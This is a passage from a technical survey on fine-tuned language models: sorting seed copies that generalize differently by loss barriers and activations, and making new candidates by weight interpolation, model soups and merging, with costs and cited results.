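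Comparing activations is another option. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* took the ten best and ten worst BERT copies on lexical overlap and compared all 190 pairs, using only MNLI data. Centred kernel alignment and stitching both told the two groups apart. For centred kernel alignment, each model processes the sample only once, so 100 models and 512 examples need about 51,000 passes. However, the paper chose the two groups in advance by HANS score and did not try to cluster the models automatically, so it is unknown whether comparing activations can sort the 80 copies in the middle.

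A model's attention patterns may also help predict how it generalizes. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a model could get perfect scores by counting or by checking the nesting. On strings such as ")(", where the two rules disagree, most models fell into two groups that each followed one rule, and a small group went by the first symbol. Models with an attention head that tracked nesting violations on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

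The head can be useful for sorting without causing the behaviour, as long as it reliably correlates with it. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, models with one common type of these heads became better at applying the nesting rule. The harder problem is that the researchers knew both rules and so knew what pattern to look for. They also caution that their tasks are synthetic, and that individual attention heads may be less informative in larger models.

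A developer with unlabelled inputs from the new setting can measure how often the candidates disagree on them. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) scores each network by its average disagreement with the rest, removes the networks with the highest scores, and repeats until the remaining ones agree. This selects good models only if good models agree with one another and bad ones don't. The BERT copies don't meet this condition. On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the average copy is right only 19% of the time, and the best copies disagree with most of the others, so this procedure would probably remove them first.

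### Predicting the strategy early

Predicting a model's final strategy partway through fine-tuning, as Juneja and colleagues suggest, would save little compute at the earliest point they tested, 44% of the way through. Suppose a developer sorts 100 QQP runs at that point and stops 12 of them, matching the share that fell into the smaller cluster on MNLI. At 5 GPU-hours per run, this saves about 34 GPU-hours, but the comparison uses 114. Early stopping would save compute overall only if the comparison used less, for example with two reference models, or if it happened much earlier in training.

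Image classifiers give some reason to think that an earlier point could work. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment of Frankle and colleagues with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The later two copies split, the lower the average loss on the line between them, and the copies became connected after a fairly small part of training. This is evidence that the region is settled early, but the researchers didn't test which rule the copies had learned.

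The most direct evidence on early prediction comes from Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They pretrained 278 small transformers, identical except for their seed, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups.

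The pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. The good and bad models separated within the first few stretches of fine-tuning and stayed apart. So the outcome was predictable early, but the researchers saw this by testing on the mixed questions, which serve as a diagnostic set. Signals that don't need such a set did worse:

- Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalized well, about what chance would give.
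- The total change in the weights during fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.40 with generalization, so it accounts for 16% of the variation.
- A linear classifier trained to read the answer from the pretrained model's activations did best. Its top tenth of models included 7 of the 15 good ones, but it missed the other 8.

Yang and Park did not measure barriers, so their results don't show whether convexity gaps would have done better. The results do suggest that copies fine-tuned with different seeds may perform too similarly for sorting to help much. Fourteen fine-tuning runs from one of the good pretrained models scored between 32% and 36%, and fourteen from one of the bad ones scored between 5% and 10%. The fine-tuning seed made a large difference only for pretrained models in between, one of which gave scores from 9% to 31%. If larger models behave like this, sorting fine-tuned copies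 would help little with a bad pretrained model and would be unnecessary with a good one. However, the experiment used tiny models in an artificial world, and the BERT copies varied a great deal even though they shared one pretrained model.

Unusual runs may also be detectable during training. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied fifty pretraining runs of language models and mapped the states that each model's weights passed through. Nearly all the maps were simple lines, and only two outlier runs had forks. Such maps might help find rare runs without comparing every pair, but these were outliers in pretraining, and the maps don't directly show whether a model relies on shortcuts.

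### Pools that barriers can't sort

A cluster can be too rare to appear in the pool. On CoLA, 1 model in 48 was separate from the rest. If that is the true rate, a pool of ten has only a 19% chance of containing such a model, and a developer would need 143 candidates for a 95% chance. Fine-tuning them would take about 30 GPU-hours and comparing them about 250. For a cluster as common as the smaller one on MNLI, 24 candidates are enough. The CoLA rate is very uncertain, because one case in 48 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 11%.

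Other pools, such as the RoBERTa copies, have barriers but no clusters, and the clustering software doesn't report this. Juneja and colleagues had it divide the RoBERTa copies into two groups anyway, as they did with the BERT copies whose classifier they had trained first. A developer who skipped the heat map might spend time looking for a difference between such groups that doesn't exist.

Clear clusters may not correspond to the difference the developer has in mind. For the QQP models, nobody has yet worked out what rule separates the clusters. A developer needs to test the models in a cluster before describing it as "ignores word order" or "handles new grammar."

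Barriers also can't expose a flaw that every candidate shares, because they only compare the candidates with one another. For example, all 100 BERT copies fail on passive sentences. Testing a single copy on a diagnostic set would reveal this, but grouping the copies would not.

### When sorting is worth the cost

If a diagnostic set exists for the behaviour that matters, it is better to run it on every candidate than to measure barriers between them. Running the set takes less computation, ranks individual models, and works whether or not the models form clusters. The same is true if someone can write a rough set in a day or two, like the few sentence templates for each heuristic in HANS.

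Sorting is more useful when nobody has a good guess about what might go wrong. In experiments by Lubana and colleagues with planted shortcuts, models on either side of a barrier responded differently to altered images. This is a reason to treat a clear block structure as a warning even before anyone knows what it means. The check takes about one GPU-hour for a pool of ten, so there is little reason not to try it. Finding no blocks is only weak reassurance, because if a cluster captures 12% of runs, a pool of ten has a 28% chance of including none of them.

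Barriers could also save money when the test is expensive, for example when experts must read long answers from each model. If a review takes four hours per model, reviewing 100 candidates takes 400 hours, while reviewing three from each of two clusters takes 24. The developer would then know roughly how the clusters differ and could drop the worse one. But the reviewers would still have to examine the final candidate, because its cluster predicts its behaviour only loosely.

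## Making new candidates by mixing weights

Interpolation can also add models to a pool. Averaging two fine-tuned models requires no training, so a new model only has to be built and tested. Based on the GPU-hours that Juneja and colleagues report, this takes about nine seconds per mixture on 512 examples, compared with about five hours to fine-tune another QQP model.

Making these models takes little compute, but they are useful only if some of them generalize better than the models they came from. A mixture that does as well as the originals on familiar data and follows the same shortcut gives a developer no real alternative to them.

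### Diagnostic scores along the line

Juneja and colleagues tested the mixtures between their five best and five worst MNLI copies on the lexical overlap part of HANS as well as on MNLI:

| Models at the two ends | MNLI loss along the line | HANS lexical overlap loss along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the worst copies | Falls in the middle | Falls well below both ends |
| Two of the best copies | Falls further | Falls slightly |
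| One of the best and one of the worst | Peaks in between | Has no matching peak |

From the first row, Juneja and colleagues infer that the basin of the bad copies contains models that generalize better than the ones training produced there. But they found that a lower HANS loss didn't reliably come with higher accuracy.

An invented example shows how loss and accuracy can move apart. Take two test cases, and let the gap be the amount by which a model's score for the wrong label exceeds its score for the right one. The loss is then ln(1 + e^gap), and a negative gap means a correct answer. Suppose the model halfway between A and B has the average of their gaps:

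| Model | Gap on case 1 | Gap on case 2 | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2 | 3.06 | 50% |
| B | −2 | 6 | 3.06 | 50% |
| Halfway | 2 | 2 | 2.13 | 0% |

Averaging cuts the loss by almost a third because it tones down the two confident mistakes, which account for most of the loss. It also turns both correct answers into mild mistakes. Something similar, though less extreme, may happen between the bad BERT copies. Juneja and colleagues think that mixtures within the two groups differ a lot in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

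Mixtures of a good and a bad copy do worse on the task the copies were trained for, and their HANS loss doesn't change in a way that makes up for it. Curved paths between good and bad copies keep the MNLI loss low but lead to worse HANS performance. They also take some training to find. The one Juneja and colleagues plotted took about 720 steps of 128 examples, roughly 8% of the examples that a single QQP fine-tuning run processes.

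### Why a mixture usually behaves like a blend

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, offer an explanation for why mixtures rarely do anything new. They compared the features (the activations at each layer) of a mixed model with those of its two parents. If f^(ℓ)(θ) stands for the features at layer ℓ of a model with weights θ, they found that

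$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models has almost the same effect as running both models and averaging their activations. This is called cross-task linearity because it holds even when the models were fine-tuned for different tasks, as long as they started from the same pretrained weights.

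To test this, the paper compares the direction and length of the two sides of the equation. The directions agreed closely at every reported layer, much more closely than the two parents' features agreed with each other, and the lengths agreed too. This held in image classifiers and in T5, a language model from Google, and also for averages of several models. More pretraining made the match closer, while the duration of fine-tuning mattered less. The paper links the effect to a flat loss surface and a short distance between the two models.

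If the match extends to the output layer, there can be no barrier. The usual classification loss is a convex function of a model's output scores, so the loss of the averaged scores is at most the average of the two losses. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for models with equal loss. A barrier between two BERT copies therefore shows that the match fails at some layer. Zhou and colleagues also describe models with linear features but no linear connectivity. However, those models were trained for different tasks and have unequal losses on any one of them, which Zhou and colleagues' definition of connectivity doesn't allow.

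Blending also limits how well a mixture can do on HANS. In the cases where a heuristic fails, the wrong answer is always "entailment". If both parents get such a case wrong, both score "entailment" above "neutral" and "contradiction". Their average does the same, so an exact blend gets the case wrong too. If two copies each get 6% of these cases right, an exact blend of them can get at most 12% right. It reaches 12% only if the copies are right on different cases and each is confident enough on those cases to outweigh the other.

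A blend can sometimes give an answer that neither parent gives. If the parents' scores for three labels are (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3), they choose the first and third labels, but the average, (1.5, 2, 1.5), is highest for the second. This can only happen when the parents disagree, so blending can't correct a case where both wrongly choose "entailment".

Real mixtures only approximate a blend. Zhou and colleagues tested the approximation on the kinds of data used to fine-tune the models, and it could be less accurate on inputs like those in HANS. Even so, it is a good reason to expect mixtures within a basin to fall somewhere between their parents in behaviour.

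### Sliding between pretrained and fine-tuned weights

The simplest recipe for a mixture needs only one fine-tuning run. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and others proposed in 2021, was designed for models such as CLIP, an image model that can classify photographs without fine-tuning by matching them to written class names. Fine-tuning CLIP on one collection of photographs raises its accuracy there but can lower it on other kinds of image. WiSE-FT works like this:

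1. Keep a copy of the pretrained weights θ₀.
2. Fine-tune the model to get θ₁.
3. Build θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) for several values of λ between 0 and 1.
4. Test these models and keep the one with the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, show why mixing weights can work. They fine-tuned CLIP twice on ImageNet and mapped the test error on the plane through the pretrained model and the two fine-tuned ones. The error surface was bowl-shaped for ImageNet and for five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of image, and none of the three models was at the point of lowest error.

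WiSE-FT doesn't suit the BERT copies because their classifier layer is still random at λ = 0, so interpolating back towards the starting weights moves the model towards guessing. WiSE-FT is more reasonable for a newer language model that answers in words, because such a model can already do part of the task before fine-tuning.

Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, tested the idea on language models that learn from a stream of different sources. After training on one source, they move the model only a fraction λ of the way from its old weights to its new ones and continue training from there. When they trained a GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text, with 512 consecutive batches from each, moving 60% of the way reduced the average loss across all ten by 0.463 bits per token, compared with 0.386 for the full move and 0.412 for training with a learning rate 60% as large.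 In supervised fine-tuning of a model with three billion weights on four kinds of puzzle, switching task every 32 examples, a λ of 0.4 raised the average gain from 30 to 42 percentage points.

The proposed explanation for why a partial move can beat a full one uses a simple model of the loss along the line. Moving a fraction λ of the way changes the loss by −gλ + hλ²/2, where g is the initial rate of improvement and h is the curvature. The loss is lowest at λ = g/h, so if h is larger than g, the full move overshoots and stopping early gives a better model. In most of the experiments where a partial move did better, the best λ ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so a developer has to try several values.

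Baumann and colleagues also looked for where interpolation stops working. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion weights on 99,000 mathematics examples, saved it at 15 points in a run of more than 20,000 steps, and interpolated between each saved model and the original. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems changed smoothly along every line, with no pronounced dip. But some of the training examples derive from GSM8K's training problems, so this result only covers data similar to the training data.

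They did find large barriers between the Qwen2.5 base models and the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which descend from them but went through more than five trillion further tokens of training, mostly on code. These are the scores for the versions with seven billion weights:

| Model | Programming problems (MBPP) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| 40% of the way to Coder | 18.2% | 43.8% |
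| Coder | 68.8% | 65.1% |

For the versions with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, mixtures in the middle also did worse than either of the two models being mixed. Models that started from the same weights therefore may not mix well once they have trained apart for long enough.

### Uniform and greedy soups

Developers who fine-tune a model many times with different settings usually keep the best run and discard the rest. A model soup averages them instead. Wortsman and colleagues describe two main recipes. A uniform soup averages the weights of all the runs. A greedy soup adds them one at a time:

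1. Sort the runs by accuracy on held-out familiar data, best first.
2. Put the best run in the soup.
3. Add the next run to the average. Keep it if the average is at least as accurate as before on the held-out data, otherwise take it out again.
4. Repeat step 3 until no runs are left.

The greedy soup starts from the best single run and accepts no change that lowers held-out accuracy, so it can't do worse than that run on the held-out data. It also excludes runs from another basin if averaging them in reduces that accuracy.

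In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, each time with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The last column gives the average accuracy on the five unfamiliar test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs.

| Method | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images |
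|---|---|---|
| Best single run on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best run on ImageNet | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Greedy soup, runs added in random order | 80.8% | 51.3% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The two best runs differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on unfamiliar images, a mild form of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The soups avoid much of this risk, beating the best run by about three points or more on unfamiliar images.

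Selecting more strictly on ImageNet seems to reduce the gain on unfamiliar images. The uniform soup uses every run and does best on unfamiliar images, although it is slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the best single run. The greedy ensemble has the highest ImageNet accuracy but gains the least on unfamiliar images of all the combinations. A developer who cares mainly about unfamiliar inputs might prefer the uniform soup, provided that all the runs share a basin.

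The gains were smaller for ViT-G, a much larger and stronger image model. Its greedy soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record in 2022, compared with 90.78% for the best run. On the unfamiliar sets, the soup scored 85.02% and the best run 84.68%.

### Averaging deliberately varied runs

As with ensembles, averaging helps most when the runs make different mistakes. If each of k models has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two models have covariance c, the error of their averaged output has the variance

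$$\frac{v}{k} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)c$$

If five models' outputs each have variance 1, the variance of their average is 0.84 when the covariance between each pair is 0.8, and 0.36 when it is 0.2. Cross-task linearity suggests that averaging the weights should have nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs, at least for models that are close together. Zhou and colleagues found that, across many groups of three models, the accuracy of averaged weights rises with the accuracy of averaged outputs.

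DiWA (diverse weight averaging), a 2022 recipe by Ramé and colleagues, builds on this principle. A developer fine-tunes the same pretrained model several times with different settings and averages the resulting weights. The settings should vary only mildly, so that the weights stay close enough to average.

Wortsman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is gained by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned CLIP models. They subtracted the average of the two models' accuracies from the accuracy of the averaged model. The gain grew with the angle between the directions in which the two runs had moved away from the pretrained weights. The angles were larger when the runs differed in learning rate or image augmentation as well as seed than when they differed only in seed.

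Experiments with different learning rates also showed that variety among the models helps only up to a point. At small learning rates, soups and ensembles performed about equally, but neither did very well. Both did best at moderate rates. At high rates, ensembles beat soups, which suggests that the models had moved too far apart to average.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound that helps explain the limit. If the curvature of the loss surface is at most κ everywhere and two models are a distance d apart, the loss of their average exceeds the average of their losses by at most

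$$\frac{\kappa d^2}{8}$$

Doubling the distance between two models' weights quadruples the upper bound on the barrier between them. The barrier may still be zero, so the bound can show that averaging is safe but not that it will fail. A developer therefore has to choose between averaging similar runs, which is safe but brings little benefit, and averaging runs that differ more, which might bring more benefit or land on a barrier.

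Most newer merging methods in Song and Zheng's survey are designed to combine the abilities of different models. TIES-Merging, for example, reduces interference between models fine-tuned for different tasks so that one merged model can do all of those tasks. Developers judge these methods by scores on the tasks the models were trained for, and a higher score there isn't evidence that the merged model has stopped relying on a shortcut.

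### Weaker results on text

Wortsman and colleagues report that soups also work for text classifiers. Juneja and colleagues interpret the same results as showing that soups help less on text than on images, and at one point write that weight averaging "fails in text classifiers". This claim is too strong for greedy soups, which by construction do no worse than the best run on the held-out data. But when the averaged weights fall on loss barriers, a greedy soup includes few of the runs and ends up close to the best single run.

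Juneja and colleagues suggest that this happens on text. If fine-tuned text classifiers fall into several basins, many averages will lie on the barriers between them. Given the share of copies in each of the two MNLI clusters, about one in five random pairs would have a barrier between them. Nobody has tested this explanation by checking whether a barrier separates the text models left out of greedy soups from those included.

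The starting classifier may explain some of the difference. In their main image experiments, Wortsman and colleagues first trained a classifier on top of the frozen pretrained model, then started every fine-tuning run from it. The same procedure removed the clusters among BERT copies when Juneja and colleagues tried it. Image soups may therefore work well partly because their runs were less likely to separate into clusters.

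A greedy soup can also leave out the model that generalizes best. On CoLA, the one model separated from the others by a barrier was the best of 48 on sentences from other papers but only average on familiar ones. A greedy soup would probably already contain other models when it reached this one, so adding it would lower accuracy on familiar sentences and the recipe would discard it.

### Averaging models trained on different data

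Fine-tuning runs can differ in their training data as well as in their seeds. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, used this to predict how well a model would do if trained on a given combination of data sources, without training it. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training text into blocks of equal size and train a separate copy of one starting model on each block.
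2. To assess a combination of blocks, average the weights of the copies trained on them.
3. Test the average and use its score to rank the combinations.

They tested this with copies of a small language model, which had 130 million weights and had already trained on 42 billion tokens. Each copy then trained on a billion tokens from one block of academic papers or Wikipedia articles. For a sample of block combinations, they also trained a single model on all the blocks in that combination. They compared perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that come next.

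On text from sources outside the training data, the averaged models were very good predictors. The table gives the correlation between each method's perplexity scores and those of the model trained on the whole combination:

| Combination | Averaged weights | Average of the copies' separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of papers | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Three blocks of papers | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Two Wikipedia topics | 0.99 | 0.94 |

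On text like the training data, scoring each copy only on text from its own block and averaging the scores was even simpler than weight averaging and worked better, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. So weight averaging is most useful for predicting performance on unfamiliar text.

Averaging weights can take far less compute than training a model on every combination. The papers cover 22 fields, which makes 231 pairs of fields. Training one copy of the model on each of the 128 blocks takes 640 GPU-hours, or five per block, after which each pair needs only averaging and testing. Training a separate model on each pair would mean training on every block 21 times, once for each pair that includes its field, for a total of 13,440 GPU-hours. Na and colleagues report 2,688 GPU-hours, but that figure matches the number of block trainings, each of which takes five GPU-hours. Training directly on all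 8,128 pairs of blocks would take more than 81,000 GPU-hours.

Because fields differ in size, however, it matters whether a developer averages the copies within each field first or gives every copy equal weight. For pairs of academic fields, averaging within fields first had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for equal weighting. For a field combined with a much smaller Wikipedia topic, equal weighting had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for averaging within fields first. Someone using the method on a new kind of data would need to train a few models directly to find out which way of averaging to use.

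This approach has an advantage over changing seeds for finding new candidates, because training copies on different text is a systematic source of differences between them. But Na and colleagues measured only perplexity, on models of up to 1.1 billion weights. A high correlation means that the averages rank the combinations correctly, but they may not match the directly trained models in quality. Na and colleagues also assumed, without measuring barriers, that the long shared training had kept the copies close on the loss surface.

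Nobody has used the method to vary shortcuts. On MNLI, a developer could train one copy on a subset rich in the 261 examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, then mix its weights with those of the other copies in different proportions. That would probably produce candidates with different HANS scores, but the developer would have to know the shortcut to pick the examples.

### A budget of five runs

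Suppose a developer can afford five fine-tuning runs. Five models form 10 pairs, and taking the points at 25%, 50% and 75% on each line gives 30 mixtures. Averages of three, four or all five models add another 16. At the costs that Juneja and colleagues report for QQP, the options compare as follows:

| Step | New models | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune five models | 5 | 25 hours |
| Build 30 mixtures and test each on 512 familiar examples | 30 | About 5 minutes |
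| Test the 30 mixtures on 5,000 diagnostic examples | 0 | At most about 45 minutes |
| Fine-tune 30 more models instead of mixing | 30 | 150 hours |

Thirty mixtures are not equivalent to thirty separate runs, though, because they all come from the same five models. For example, 12% of the MNLI copies are in the smaller cluster, so there is a 53% chance that all five models come from the larger one, in which case no mixture crosses between clusters. There is a 36% chance that exactly one of the five comes from the smaller cluster. In that case, 12 of the 30 mixtures lie on lines between the clusters, where they are likely to do worse on MNLI.

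The mixtures also vary less than their parents. In the larger cluster, scores on the lexical overlap part of HANS average 30%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. If a halfway mixture scores the average of its two parents, the standard deviation among such mixtures is 11/√2, or about 8 points, and no mixture beats the best of the five parents. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs would score about 43% on average, and the best after 30 more runs would score about 53%.

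Soups of image classifiers often beat all their ingredients on unfamiliar images, which is better than this assumption allows. Testing the mixtures takes less than an hour, so a developer who already has the five runs and a diagnostic set should probably try them before training more. Without a diagnostic set, the mixtures are much less useful, because the developer can't tell from familiar examples which of them generalizes better.

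### What it takes to leave a basin

If the models being mixed all lie in one convex basin, every weighted average of them lies there too, so mixing can't produce a model outside it. Models within the basin can still differ in useful ways, as the spread of HANS scores within the larger MNLI cluster shows, but the developer is choosing among weighted averages of models that training has already found.

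Developers can also make candidates that lie past the ends of the line between two models' weights. In task arithmetic, which Zhou and colleagues also studied, a developer subtracts the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a "task vector" that represents what fine-tuning changed. Subtracting this vector from the pretrained weights gives a model that does worse on that task but mostly keeps its other abilities. Cross-task linearity explains this, since subtracting the vector roughly subtracts the features that fine-tuning added.

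In principle, someone could fine-tune a model on examples that reward a shortcut and subtract the resulting change in weights. This hasn't been tried on HANS, and it again requires knowing the shortcut. The subtraction would also remove whatever else the model learned from those examples. Extrapolating a long way has the same problem as mixing distant models, because nothing keeps the loss low far from the weights that training reached.

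The other ways of leaving a basin require training:

- Fresh seeds sometimes reach another cluster, but each one costs a full fine-tuning run, and the developer can't choose where it ends up.
- Small changes to the weights early in fine-tuning, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, can also send a run elsewhere. The run still has to continue to the end, so this saves little over a fresh seed.
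- The barrier loss of Lubana and colleagues pushes a model away from its old basin on purpose, but it needs clean examples to steer the model towards something better.

Mixing weights therefore complements retraining. A developer could spend most of the budget on training runs that have a real chance of differing, by varying the seed, the classifier's starting weights or the data, and then interpolate between the resulting models for a few minutes to find out which share a basin. Averaging models from the same basin takes little compute and can give a slightly more robust model, but averaging across basins mostly produces models that do worse on the original task.
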